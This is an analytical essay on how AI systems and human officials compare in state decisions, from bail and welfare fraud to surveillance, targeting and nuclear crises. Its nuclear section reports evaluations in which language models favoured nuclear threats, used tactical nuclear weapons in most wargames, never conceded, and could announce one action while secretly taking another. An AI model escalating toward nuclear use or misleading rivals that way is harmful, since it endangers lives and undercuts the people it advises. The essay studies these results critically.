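Many agencies hope to avoid choosing between an official and an AI system by having the system advise the official. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 studies to see how well this works. The studies, published between January 2020 and June 2023, had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

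The human-AI pairs did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the two was better alone. That gap was small to moderate, about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely results vary). The pairs tended to do worse than the better of the two when they had to choose between given options, as a judge or a targeting officer does. They did better when creating something, such as a piece of writing, although few studies covered such tasks.

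How well people and AI did together depended largely on which was stronger. In one experiment on telling bird species apart, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right only 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. A likely explanation is that the people who knew birds could tell when to ignore the AI. The people judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance, so they couldn't tell when the AI was wrong and sometimes overruled it when it was right.

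The mid-Atlantic judges fit this pattern, since most of them did worse than the algorithm and overriding its recommendations made decisions worse. The Wisconsin trial, published later, fits less well. Its judges seem to have been better than the score, so by Vaccaro's findings they should have done better still with its help. Giving them the score made no measurable difference, possibly because it contained little that they couldn't already see in the file.

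The experiments in the meta-analysis are also old by AI standards. As models improve, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, where the person is less accurate than the machine but makes the final decision. An agency that adds an official to a more accurate machine may then give up some accuracy in exchange for that person's context and accountability. That may still be the right choice, but the agency shouldn't assume that the official makes the decision more accurate. Many buyers would compare the official and machine together with the official alone, and would see an improvement even when the machine alone would have done better.

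### Nuclear crises

Bail research is difficult because half the answers are missing, and in a nuclear crisis there may be no way to find the right answer at all. If a president makes a threat and the enemy backs down, nobody learns whether the enemy would have backed down anyway. Researchers have therefore mostly studied how language models behave in imaginary crises, without scoring their decisions as right or wrong.

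In August 2026, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues published the largest such study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 9,514 prompts based on 151 scenarios, changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences about the danger. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses. Jensen and colleagues study advice because, by their count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to leave the decision itself to humans.

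About half of the scenarios were about escalation, with five options: do nothing to escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. The models chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of their responses, depending on the model, and almost all of these were threats. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its responses, and Claude never did.

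The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed on only 43% of the prompts. On 24%, they included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. Some inconsistency was to be expected, because the researchers shuffled the options each time and ran the models at a setting that makes their output partly random. But an adviser using a chatbot would normally see only one answer, with no sign that the next might have been different.

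But consistency wouldn't make the advice safe. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also chose nuclear use most often. Not every difference between answers is a mistake, either. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias because states have different nuclear policies, and a good adviser would take account of them.

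Multiple-choice questions leave out most of what happens in a crisis, including what the other side does next. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, which reports a simulation that includes the other side's responses. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games lasting 329 turns in total. On each turn, each player announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Sometimes an accident made an action more aggressive than the player had chosen, and only that player knew it was an accident.

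The models could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight of these were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. At best they reduced the violence or went back to where they had started. Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons or went further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, on the fourth turn of one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an action that was already extreme.

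GPT-5.2's behavior seemed to depend heavily on deadlines. Without a deadline, it was cautious and lost every game, but with one it won 75% of games, partly by escalating sharply near the end. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't be sure that the deadlines alone caused the change. Even so, a general who had watched only the games without deadlines would have badly misjudged how the model would behave in the others.

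These results are a good reason to keep such models away from launch decisions, but weak evidence that people would do better. Neither study put the same scenarios to a matched group of human players. Payne calls the models' use of nuclear weapons remarkably high by historical standards, but historical leaders were risking real cities. People can also be reckless in games, as American officials were in 1983 when they escalated to a huge nuclear exchange in a war game called Proud Prophet. Nearly all of Payne's games also ended with one side's total defeat, which may make conceding look pointless.

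Jensen and colleagues cite a direct comparison with experts, a 2024 study in which Max Lamparth and others ran a US–China war game without nuclear options and found that models could be more aggressive than national security specialists. That is worrying, but the game had no correct answer, so nobody can show that the specialists' restraint was the better choice. Companies have released newer models since both 2026 studies, and somebody would have to rerun the tests to find out whether those models are more or less restrained.

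### Where anyone could keep score

Whether a state can compare its officials with an AI system depends on what it learns after each decision and whether it can check some cases at random.

| Decision | If the state acts | If it holds back | Can it fill the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search a bag | The searcher sees what is inside | A missed weapon may go unnoticed | Yes, by opening some bags at random |
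| Jail a defendant before trial | Nobody learns what he would have done | Courts record missed dates and new arrests | Partly, by using chance differences between judges |
| Strike a suspected fighter | Investigators may establish who he was, if they can reach the site | Nobody may ever learn who he was | Only partly, by testing on recorded cases where the answer is known |
| Make a nuclear threat | Nobody learns whether restraint would have worked | Nobody learns whether a threat would have worked | No, there are too few cases and none repeats |

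There is fairly good evidence that machines make fewer mistakes than officials in routine decisions made thousands of times from a written file, provided that someone sets the threshold sensibly and tests the system locally. The evidence is also good for long searches through images, where psychologists have measured how human attention fails. Neither kind of evidence extends far into national security. Terrorists are much rarer than defendants who miss court and more likely to adapt to the system, and the bail studies count arrests rather than crimes.

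None of these studies compares how accurately soldiers and machines choose human targets. An army could make part of this comparison by showing its officers and its software the same recorded footage, with real threats as rare as they are on patrol, and publishing both sets of errors.

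## How automated monitoring of a population fails

Future attackers are thousands of times rarer in a whole population than people who get arrested again are among bail defendants. A state that monitors everyone to find them will therefore get mostly false alarms, even from a very accurate system.

### The arithmetic of rare threats

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If the system correctly flags 99% of the threats and clears 99% of everyone else, it will flag about ten real threats. It will also flag 1% of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000, so only about one flag in a thousand will be correct.

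A monitoring system that is 99% accurate can still be wrong about almost everyone it flags if real threats are rare. Suppose one person in 100,000 is a threat. If the system wrongly flags 1% of innocent people, it will flag about 1,000 of them for every threat it finds, so about 99.9% of the people it flags will be innocent. Many people expect 99% of the flags to be correct, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

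The state could test the flagged people again. Each positive test multiplies the odds that someone is a threat by (1−m)/f, where m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate. In this case, that factor is 99. The odds start at about 1 to 100,000 and rise to about 1 to 1,000 (0.1%) after one positive test, about 1 to 10 (9%) after two, and nearly 10 to 1 (91%) after three.

This works only if the tests make their mistakes independently. Suppose a clerk has mixed up the police files of 100 of the 10,000 innocent people with those of terrorists, and all three tests use those files. Those 100 people will fail every test. The table shows what happens to the innocent people in that case, and in a worse one where half of the 10,000 have a similar problem.

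| | Real threats still flagged | Innocent people still flagged: independent errors | 1% of false alarms shared | Half of false alarms shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one test | 9.9 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| After two | 9.8 | 100 | about 200 | about 5,050 |
| After three | 9.7 | 1 | about 100 | about 5,000 |
| Final flags that are right | | 91% | 9% | 0.2% |

A very small overlap in the tests' false alarms causes most of the loss in reliability. If three tests share just one false alarm in a hundred, they are no better than two independent tests.

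Even independent tests have drawbacks. Most monitoring is continuous, and if the state repeated all three tests every week, it would flag about 52 innocent people a year instead of one. Only about one flagged person in six would then be a real threat. Running the tests in sequence also means that if five of the ten plotters learn to avoid being flagged by the first test, perhaps by leaving their phones at home, they will never face the later ones.

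Real monitoring systems produce many false alarms. Airlines give passenger records to European governments, whose software checks them against databases and lists of suspicious features. In a 2022 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice noted that human reviewers had rejected at least five in six of the software's matches from 2018 and 2019. The court still allowed the system. According to *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), the court relied on human review and on conditions for the use of self-learning software to control the false alarms.

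Shared errors can also be hard to recognise. In February 2025 a woman in Manhattan told police that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. Officers ran a security-camera image through facial-recognition software, which suggested several men. She picked one of them, Trevis Williams, from a set of photographs. Police arrested him in April and held him for more than two days. The New York Times reported that he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and that his phone had been miles away. Prosecutors dropped the case in July.

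The witness's identification was weaker confirmation of the software's match than it seemed, because the software had searched a large database for faces like the culprit's. If such a search suggests an innocent man, he will probably look like the culprit, so a witness is likely to make the same mistake. A bigger database makes this worse because it is likely to contain a closer lookalike.

Facial recognition can be very accurate when police use it to look for people on a list. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and reported 962 arrests and only ten false alerts, or about one for every 300,000 faces. Eight of the ten false alerts were for Black people, and nobody knows how many wanted people the cameras missed. Because wanted people are rare in any crowd, a less accurate system could produce far more false alarms than arrests.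 South Wales Police scanned more than 50,000 faces at mass gatherings between January and August 2019 and identified nine people for arrest, according to Zalnieriute's *Power and Protest*. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, that many scans would produce about 500 false alarms.

The camera system in London compared faces with photographs, and an officer could check a match within minutes. A prediction that someone will become a terrorist can't be checked against a photograph, and an officer who stops that person may never find out whether it was right.

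### The autocrat's calibration dilemma

Democracies that detain thousands of innocent people can expect lawsuits and angry voters, and Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that such mistakes hurt autocrats too. If a regime lowers the threshold for calling someone a risk, it punishes more innocent people, who learn that obedience does not protect them. If it raises the threshold, it misses more of its real opponents. They call this trade-off "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and think no future system will remove it.

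Automated monitoring fails partly because people adapt. Once citizens know that the authorities search for certain words or watch certain places, they switch to coded language, private chats and masks. During protests in China in November 2022, demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words to detect. A system trained on past behaviour therefore becomes less accurate, and the regime has to keep retraining it.

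Repression also reduces the data available for that retraining. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how China's censorship models run short of examples because people censor themselves. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Eddie Yang reports an experiment in which censorship AI was less accurate where past censorship and repression had been greater. Its accuracy fell furthest during crises, when people said what they really thought, so a model that looked accurate in a quiet year could fail when the regime most needed it. Yang found that more data did not easily fix the problem.

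Officials distort the data as well. The Chinese government judges local officials partly on whether their areas stay calm, so they have a reason to hide unrest. When leaders demand vigilance, the same officials may exaggerate threats to look diligent. Companies may overstate the accuracy of the surveillance systems they sell. A false report may be more convincing when it comes as a score from a computer.

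Anastasopoulos and Lian predict that rulers who cannot settle on a good threshold will swing between tight and loose control, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is the end of China's zero-Covid policy. Officials enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years, protests spread across the country, and on 7 December 2022 the government announced a sweeping relaxation of the rules. It also detained or pressured some protesters.

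The sudden reversal of the lockdown policy is weak evidence for a theory about prediction systems. Lockdowns were mostly blunt rules that applied to whole districts, and the policy was already under severe economic strain when the protests began. The government could have reversed the policy just as suddenly without any software. The case shows that an autocracy may suddenly abandon unpopular controls, but it does not show that alarm thresholds were the reason.

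### The Health Code and the Henan bank depositors

Those controls included the Health Code, a phone app that gave each person a green, yellow or red code. A green code let people into public places, while a red code meant quarantine and no public transport. The app sometimes gave people red codes by mistake. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, these people got no clear explanation and had no workable way to appeal.

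In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Depositors travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money, and found that their pandemic health codes had turned red although they had followed the rules. An official investigation in June concluded that two city officials, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, had decided to give them red codes for reasons unrelated to the epidemic. Two other officials and a manager at a data company carried out the decision. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that 1,317 depositors received red codes, including 871 who were outside the province.

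The authorities dismissed Feng, demoted Zhang and gave the other three demerits. This evidently did not stop the abuse, since Sixth Tone reported the next month that depositors' codes were still turning red. The investigators were the city's own disciplinary authorities, so they were unlikely to blame anyone much more senior.

A better algorithm would not have protected the depositors, because officials chose to give them red codes that falsely marked them as infectious. The false data could also mislead the state. Anyone who later used the red codes to estimate infections in Henan would have counted more than a thousand people who had only tried to withdraw their savings.

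The app's secrecy helped the officials at first, since a healthy person with a red code could easily assume he had been near somebody infected. It stopped helping because they turned the codes red for so many people with the same grievance, who complained online and to the media. A lone dissident would have found it much harder to show that his code had been turned red deliberately.

### Would better AI remove the dilemma?

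Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate their case when they describe the perfect police state as "mathematically out of reach" and say that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. In the three-test example, which uses their numbers, the tests end up flagging nearly ten real threats and one innocent person. The regime would still have to choose a threshold, but that choice would matter very little.

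A large state may also be able to handle many false alarms. At a 1% false-alarm rate, one scan of China's 1.4 billion people would flag about 14 million innocent people. If an officer spent half an hour on each file, reviewing them all would take about seven million hours, or a year's work for roughly 4,000 people. China has about two million police officers, so it could staff these reviews.

The harder problem is that those officers may learn little new in half an hour. To separate a future rebel from someone who merely buys odd books, they need evidence that the first test did not use, but much of what the state knows about a person comes from the same phone and files. Developers also have few examples of rebels to train a model on, and they cannot find out whether the people the state detained would have rebelled. Because these obstacles come from the data and the people watched, better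 AI might reduce them without removing them. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore make a good case that predicting dissent will stay difficult, but they have not proved it impossible.

An autocrat may not need to predict dissent if he can frighten people out of protesting. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether facial recognition has this effect in China. Police buy more of the technology after unrest, so simply comparing places with and without it could make it look as if it caused protests. The study instead uses the weather, which affects the likelihood of protests but is outside police control. If facial recognition suppresses unrest, protest-friendly weather should lead to fewer additional protests where police have more of the technology.

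The data included 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020, according to MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*. Where police had bought substantially more facial-recognition AI (one standard deviation), the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest was a quarter smaller. Where they had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect was half as large. Cameras without the AI made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by other government departments. This makes it less likely that the places with more police AI were simply better governed.

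Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate the effect on unrest directly. Their estimate for AI without the cameras is also rather uncertain, and is statistically significant in only two of the four versions of the analysis. The records of unrest came from news reports, which censors could have affected. Still, this is some of the best evidence available, and it counts against the view that false alarms make the technology useless to autocrats.

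It is compatible with a narrower version of the dilemma, though. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can identify people the state already knows about. The state has a protester's identity card photograph on file, and he will be afraid if he believes the police could match it to his face. They add that this kind of fear makes people pretend to be loyal, which leaves their rulers ignorant of how angry they are. The fear may also wear off once people see the system fail. In Iran, street cameras did not make women obey the dress code or prevent the mass protests of January 2026. The government survived by killing people, perhaps more than 30,000. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026), Lian argues that autocrats who can see everything still depend on enforcers who may shirk or disobey.

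The dilemma also assumes that false alarms harm the ruler. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) catalogues monitoring systems under several kinds of government, from British facial-recognition vans to China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police used in the Xinjiang region against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. According to leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform identified 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for its detention camps, and formally detained another 706.

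Hardly any of those people can have been terrorists, but the Chinese government did not loosen its controls in response, at least not for a long time. The victims belonged to a minority that could not vote, sue or easily protest, so the government could ignore a huge number of errors. Even people who are free to object don't always do so. The survey in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* found that passengers were surprisingly tolerant of false alarms. A backlash depends on who gets flagged and whether they have any power, so the prospect of one is a poor safeguard for the people most likely to need protection.

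### Patrols that create their own evidence

Monitoring can also go wrong because of the records police create. Some forces send patrols where software predicts crimes will happen. The offences those patrols find go into the records that the software uses to predict where to send the next patrols.

Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of drug dealing. Past patrols happened to spend more time in North, so the police have recorded 60 offences there and 40 in South. Each day the software sends its one patrol to the district with more recorded offences, where it finds one offence. After 100 days the records show 160 offences in North and still 40 in South, because the software never sent the patrol to South. North now seems to have four times as much drug dealing as South.

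A department could avoid this by dividing patrol time in proportion to the records, with 60% in North and 40% in South. After 100 more offences were recorded, the totals would be 120 and 80. The split would still be 60/40, but it would now appear to rest on twice as much evidence. The results would be worse if North had slightly more drug dealing than South. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) showed that in a model of this kind, the district with more crime eventually gets nearly all the patrols, however small the real difference.

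One proposed remedy for feedback in predictive policing is to give less weight to offences that patrols find in places they visit often. Reports from the public also help. People report burglaries whether or not a patrol is nearby, but a drug deal usually enters the records only if an officer sees it, so feedback is a bigger danger for drug offences. It could be worse still for terrorism, since officers may find suspicious behaviour mainly in the communities they watch.

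In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published predictive-policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California, and compared the areas it chose with estimates of drug use based on a national survey. The estimates suggested that drug use was spread across the city, but the algorithm repeatedly chose areas where police had already made many drug arrests. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people. Because this was a simulation and the algorithm was designed for other crimes, the study shows how the software could go wrong but not how often it has.

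The best-known field test, run in Los Angeles by Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues, compared days when officers followed an algorithm's predictions with days when they followed human analysts' predictions. In 2018 the researchers reported no significant difference in the racial mix of the people arrested. Two of them had founded the company that sold the software, which is a reason for some caution. The bigger problem is that the analysts used the same police records as the algorithm, so the trial could not detect a bias that both shared. The result suggests that the software did not worsen any existing racial bias in arrests.

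A police force cannot know whether there is more crime in North or only more police unless it sends some patrols to randomly chosen places and compares what they find with the predictions. It would have to accept that a few patrols would be less productive.

### Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Courts and public inquiries have investigated automated enforcement at welfare agencies much more thoroughly than anyone has been able to investigate intelligence services. Welfare agencies look for wrongdoing in large populations and punish the people they find, though they don't hunt for terrorists. Three cases from rich democracies show how much harm fairly ordinary software can do.

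Australia's "Robodebt" scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. The government compared the income people declared while on benefits with what their employers reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person could not explain why, the system often divided the employer's figure evenly across the period it covered. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The system could treat her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight all year, including the months when she had no income, and demand her benefits back.

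The law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, so the method was unlawful as well as inaccurate. Government lawyers had warned about it in 2014. According to the royal commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), officials had previously treated such mismatches only as a reason to investigate. They checked about 20,000 files a year by hand. The new scheme was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three years, with as little staff involvement as possible. People had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

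According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the first payments were due between October 2026 and March 2027, and people who asked for an individual assessment would wait until at least mid-2028.

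The harm came from a bad rule in a system that was not technically opaque, since anyone could check an average with a calculator. People could also appeal, and a tribunal repeatedly rejected the method, but the government kept using it on everyone else. Correcting one person's debt on appeal does little good if the agency can repeat the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times.

The American state of Michigan made a different mistake with MiDAS, a computer system for unemployment benefits. Between October 2013 and August 2015 it accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The state charged penalties of up to four times the disputed amount and seized wages and tax refunds. News stories often say that 93% of the accusations were wrong, but that figure came from an early review of only some of the cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) shows. The full review appeared the following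 year in State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by the computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The two rows together show about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the cases. The investigators may not have caused the whole difference between the rows, because the computer may have sent them a different kind of case. Either way, 44% is a terrible reversal rate for decisions that investigators had handled.

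In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to cheat. MiDAS had often detected a real problem with a payment but wrongly labeled it fraud. The main fault was again a bad rule, which treated a discrepancy as evidence of dishonesty.

The lack of an effective appeal made the damage much worse. People appealed in only 4,955 of the cases, about 7%, partly because the agency had sent many notices to online accounts that people no longer used. Secrecy also contributed, as Government Technology reported that officials refused to say how or why the system had made its false accusations. But they were withholding information about an ordinary computer system, which is a different problem from a learned model that nobody can explain. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the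 Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

Opacity mattered more in the Netherlands, where the tax office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters over childcare benefits. A parliamentary committee found in 2020 that an innocent administrative error could be enough to start a fraud investigation, the Associated Press reported. Some parents who had made small mistakes had to repay a whole year's benefits, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

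The Dutch tax office used a model that learned from past cases to choose which applications officials should examine. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the model counted not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of risk. Officials were not told why an application had received a high score, so they had little chance of noticing that nationality was part of the reason. Discrimination also occurred outside the model. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that the tax office had admitted singling out some 11,000 families for scrutiny because they had dual nationality.

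The model affected whom officials investigated, but the law and the way officials applied it determined what happened next. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a later inquiry, blames badly designed laws, officials who treated mistakes as fraud, and a parliament that demanded toughness. It also finds that the use of risk profiles violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment. Opacity helped to hide unfair selection, but the severe repayment rules ruined people, and would have done so even if officials had picked the files at random. Parents could appeal to the courts, but for years the judges upheld the repayment demands even though, according to the inquiry, they knew how devastating the results were.

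## Does a human check catch the machine's mistakes?

Michigan's investigators were supposed to catch the computer's mistakes, but they let through almost 10,000 false accusations of fraud. European officials who reviewed automated matches from passenger records rejected at least five in six. Knowing that a person reviews a system's output is therefore not enough to know how many errors will get past.

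### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much, leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, as when a guard detains a traveller because of a false match. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a guard overlooks a knife because the scanner didn't beep.

In a 1999 study, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, and gave some of them an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the researchers had told them the instruments were reliable.

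Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's output when it is more reliable than the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it do better than a person. They lost confidence faster in the algorithm than in a human who made similar mistakes. Aversion may be one reason many bail judges overrode an algorithm that was better than they were. An agency can't fix automation bias just by telling its staff to be sceptical of the computer, because they may start rejecting good advice as well.

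### Why a better machine can have a worse overseer

In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, volunteers flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system watched the engines. They noticed 82% of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant. A later review of such research, cited by Kahn and colleagues, also found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

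Checking the machine less carefully is partly a sensible use of attention. If a machine is wrong once in a thousand cases and a proper check takes ten minutes, an overseer has to work for about 167 hours to find one error. Few people can stay alert for that long with nothing to find, as experiments on baggage screening showed. Overseers also lose practice at the task itself once the machine does most of it.

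A less watchful overseer doesn't necessarily make the arrangement worse. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and its overseer catches 80 of them, leaving 20. A better machine makes only 10 errors, and its bored overseer catches 3, leaving 7. The second arrangement is safer, so a state would be right to buy it. But if the state bought it because "a human reviews every decision," it would be mistaken about the source of that safety, nearly all of which comes from the machine.

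### The West Point experiment

Armies hope training can produce officers who avoid both automation bias and algorithm aversion. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn and colleagues compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. All 702 had attended university and were 25 or younger, to match the cadets.

The participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft obscured and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice, and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.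 Half of the advice was wrong. To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer themselves.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer (share of all easier rounds with AI advice) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer (share of rounds where the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
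| Did not switch when the AI was right (share of all easier rounds with AI advice) | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were thus less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI's advice. They also sensibly gave more weight to advisers that had been through extensive testing, changing their answers nearly twice as often (8.5% of rounds, against 4.6%). Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference to them. The public responded about equally to tested and untested advisers.

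The members of the public scored 52% during practice, barely better than chance, so some may have followed the AI because they had no idea what the answer was, which would be reasonable rather than biased. But the gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

The last row of the table probably exaggerates algorithm aversion, which appears severe in both groups. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. Each cadet did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about four rounds out of nine, which comes to about 524 easier rounds with advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to cover rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer. A cadet who sensibly kept that answer would count as averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's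 first answer.

The experiment also can't show that West Point's training made the difference, because the cadets weren't randomly assigned to attend. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took it in 2025. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it, and none was yet an officer. More importantly, the experiment tested only errors of commission, and its advice was wrong half the time. An officer using a good targeting system might see one error in hundreds of correct recommendations, and overseers stop looking under those conditions. The results are an encouraging sign that young officers can resist bad advice in a short test, but they reveal little about how officers would respond after days of war.

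### Two false missile warnings

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations that would have picked up real missiles. The stations had detected none, and within minutes the officers concluded that the warning was false.

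On 3 June 1980 the screens again showed an attack, and bomber crews started their engines. This time the number of missiles kept changing with no pattern, and different command posts saw different numbers. The sensors again showed no launches. Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent chip. The warning centre constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the failing chip sometimes replaced a zero with a two.

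Like Petrov three years later, these officers could check sensors that did not depend on the failed part, and they had a few minutes to do so. Their job was easier in 1980 because the numbers on the screens made no sense. If the faulty system had steadily reported the same 200 missiles at every command post, it would have been more convincing, though the sensors would still have contradicted it.

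### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot crews had less time to check the machine's output and less information to check it against. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to base in the early hours of 23 March. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The crew queried the aircraft's identification transponder and got no reply. According to the British inquiry, they had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had limited contact with headquarters. Their training had focused on recognising threats, not on spotting false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had waited,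 the Tornado's changing path would probably have led the software to reclassify it.

On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18 that the Patriot system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre recounts that an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired on its own once the launchers were ready.

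In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software. It also pointed out that real targets had been rare. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles in a campaign where coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even a tiny false-alarm rate was therefore likely to endanger friendly pilots eventually, and the crews were poorly prepared to recognise a false alarm.

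Blaming all of this on automation bias would be unfair. If the Tornado had been a missile, hesitating could have killed the Patriot crew. They followed the rules with the information they had, and a human check under those conditions could add very little.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, a false report about a Chinese ship's cargo got as far as it did partly because it looked ordinary. CNN broke the story in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives a fuller summary of how the error spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and generated the false claim that the ship was carrying parts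 for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this claim into a standard intelligence report, which circulated in the military.

The report's format was familiar to the officers who read it, but they apparently could not see how weak its basis was. If a person had written it from scratch, it might have contained signs of doubt, such as a vague source or a gap in the argument. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former air force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty in their sources, but AI makes it much easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

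Armed personnel were already preparing to board the ship when someone found the mistake. Schuler credits officials who looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, whereas The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at Special Operations Command. The whole story comes from four anonymous sources, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

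People caught this error, which defenders of human checks can count as a success, but only by returning to the original evidence after the aircraft had taken off. The analyst, who was the first human check, had already failed, as had anyone who passed the report on without looking at its sources.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility or released its inquiry, so most of what follows comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

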